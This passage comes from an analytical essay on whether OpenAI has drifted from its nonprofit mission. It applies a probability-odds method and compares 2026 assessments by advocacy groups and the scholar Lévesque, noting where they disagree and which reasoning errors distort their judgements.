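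The assessor can multiply the factors only if each one measures what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Brockman's 2017 journal, for example, includes both his worry about claiming to be committed to the nonprofit and his question about how to reach $1 billion. If the factors for disclosure and gain both rest on that journal, the assessor has counted one document twice. Dropping the last factor, the one for gain, leaves odds of 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. If the evidence of gain also includes something new, such as the way OpenAI awarded Brockman his shares, a factor between 1 and 1.5 would be fair. A factor of 1.2 would give about 74%.

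Readers who disagree with these numbers can replace them. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability of drift, all four factors | Probability without the factor for gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 71% |
| Start at 1 to 3, expecting adaptation | 55% | 44% |
| Start at 3 to 1, expecting drift | 92% | 88% |
| Set disclosure at 1 | 64% | 55% |
| Set sacrifice at 0.4 | 64% | 55% |

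The starting odds matter more here than the argument about double counting. Two people could agree on every piece of evidence and still finish at 55% and 92% because they began with different views of what companies do under commercial pressure. They should state those views instead of hiding them in the factors.

With the other factors fixed, the factor for sacrifice would have to fall to about 0.22 to bring the odds back to even, so OpenAI would have to make a sacrifice that is about four and a half times more likely from a faithful company than from one that had drifted. Stopping work to help a rival under the stop-and-assist clause might qualify, but another short delay to a model would not.

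The assessor has to judge how serious the drift is separately from how probable it is. A 78% probability of drift does not measure how far OpenAI has moved from its mission. The assessor may be nearly certain of a small departure, or may think a disastrous one is unlikely but still worth preventing.

### What outside assessors have concluded

Three groups of critics and scholars published assessments between September and November 2026. They asked different questions, so their results can't be tallied as answers to whether OpenAI drifted.

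Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments from the restructuring agreements. Five people from two advocacy groups signed its September update, three from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and two from Encode AI. The table shows how many commitments received each rating.

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
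| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The campaign passed OpenAI on 13 of 20 commitments, but for eight of those it only presumed compliance, generally because it knew of nothing to the contrary. One of the eight was the commitment to meet regularly with the attorneys general. Two months later, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The allegation doesn't prove a breach, since executives can attend every meeting and still withhold documents, but it does show that a presumption of compliance is weak evidence.

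The commitments also differ greatly in importance. Keeping the headquarters in California takes up one row, and so does considering only the mission in safety decisions. The three ratings of "potentially noncompliant" concern that safety rule, the resources the company gives the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors, all of which affect whether the Foundation can check the company. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit has the power to halt a release.

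The October *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, probably wrote it, judging by a letter it quotes that closely matches the coalition's wording in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The report card criticised OpenAI for removing safety from its mission and closing safety teams. It also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, citing a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares, though Altman's stake was too small to be much of a motive.

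*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, examines whether a company's legal structure affects what it does. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared Google, a conventional company, with OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all three end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

"Any" is too strong. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for weeks in 2026, and eleven days after Lévesque's study appeared, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons, but a study that counts every conflict as a win for profit can't distinguish a company that sometimes slows down from one that never does.

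The assessors disagree most directly about the mission itself. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant because its mission had not changed since the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* counted the loss of the word "safely" against it, citing Fortune (2026) on the nonprofit's tax filing. They used different baseline texts. The *Report Card* is also wrong that OpenAI dissolved all four teams after dropping safety during the restructuring, since the superalignment team closed in May 2024, well before the recapitalisation.

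They also reached different results on the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. Not For Private Gain listed it as still open in early September. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. That met the condition as both groups understood it, so the entry is out of date. The Report Card calls the appointment the "bare minimum", which is right about the number of directors, since nine of the Foundation's 11 still sit on both boards, but less fair to the choice of Christiano. The campaign had asked for someone with expertise in overseeing the company, and he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

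A deeper disagreement is about whether structure affects conduct at all. Not For Private Gain says the nonprofit's remaining powers matter more than ever, whereas Lévesque found that very different structures led to similar conduct. If Lévesque is right, OpenAI could honour all 20 commitments and still behave like its rivals. OpenAI's claim to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" could be true of its formal structure without that structure affecting its decisions.

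Where the assessors agree, they are partly relying on the same evidence. The Report Card cites Not For Private Gain on the Safety and Security Committee's lack of resources, and both rely on the Musk trial and the Hugging Face attack. Someone using the odds method shouldn't give the two separate factors.

### Errors that distort the judgement

Hindsight makes earlier decisions look worse, or better, than they were. In the November complaint, the California Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Some evidence supports this, such as the staff's decision on 27 June to let a suspicious evaluation continue. Other signs look significant only in hindsight. For example, Not For Private Gain mentions that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, but people leave companies for many reasons.

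Hindsight can also bias the judgement in OpenAI's favour. The 2019 structure looks like an inspired way to fund a charity now that the Foundation has $167 billion, but nobody could have counted on that result at the time.

Lawsuits create a different distortion. Because Musk sued, outsiders have read Brockman's journal and seen a list of Altman's investments. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta, citing messages between Altman and Microsoft executives that it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board. According to The Sacramento Bee (2026), the coalition also wanted Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract and compel OpenAI to produce documents about conflicts of interest.

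Musk's lawyers chose the documents that helped Musk, and nobody has searched the private papers of every rival's founders. If lawyers read everything, they might find an embarrassing passage about money at 90% of companies that had drifted and 75% of those that had not, so finding one would multiply the odds of drift by only 1.2. Trial evidence should still count, because the best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee can delay a model is Kolter's testimony in the same trial.

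The sacrifice test depends on what a profit-seeking firm would have done, so applying it to OpenAI requires knowing what is normal at other companies. Lévesque's comparison is valuable for this reason, even if its conclusion is too sweeping. If Google tests a model for as long as OpenAI does, OpenAI's testing is no sign of special commitment. But matching Google wouldn't show that OpenAI has kept the promises in its baseline text, because it promised more than Google did.

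The hardest error to notice is choosing the criteria after reaching the verdict. The Report Card says that "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first, and that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has proved this right. Someone who starts from that view can find fault with almost anything OpenAI does. The Report Card describes Christiano's appointment as coming "at the last minute", although by its own account the appointment was about six weeks early. OpenAI's defenders make the same mistake when they choose its number of users as the measure of its success.

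Not For Private Gain did better in November 2025, when it published five indicators to check over the following year. One was whether the nonprofit would receive enough staff and resources to oversee the company. OpenAI could have met that indicator, so it is meaningful evidence that the campaign later found no dedicated staff. Before reading the record, an assessor can likewise write down the baseline text, the criteria and the evidence that would move each factor above or below 1. Better still, a critic and a defender of OpenAI could agree on that list.
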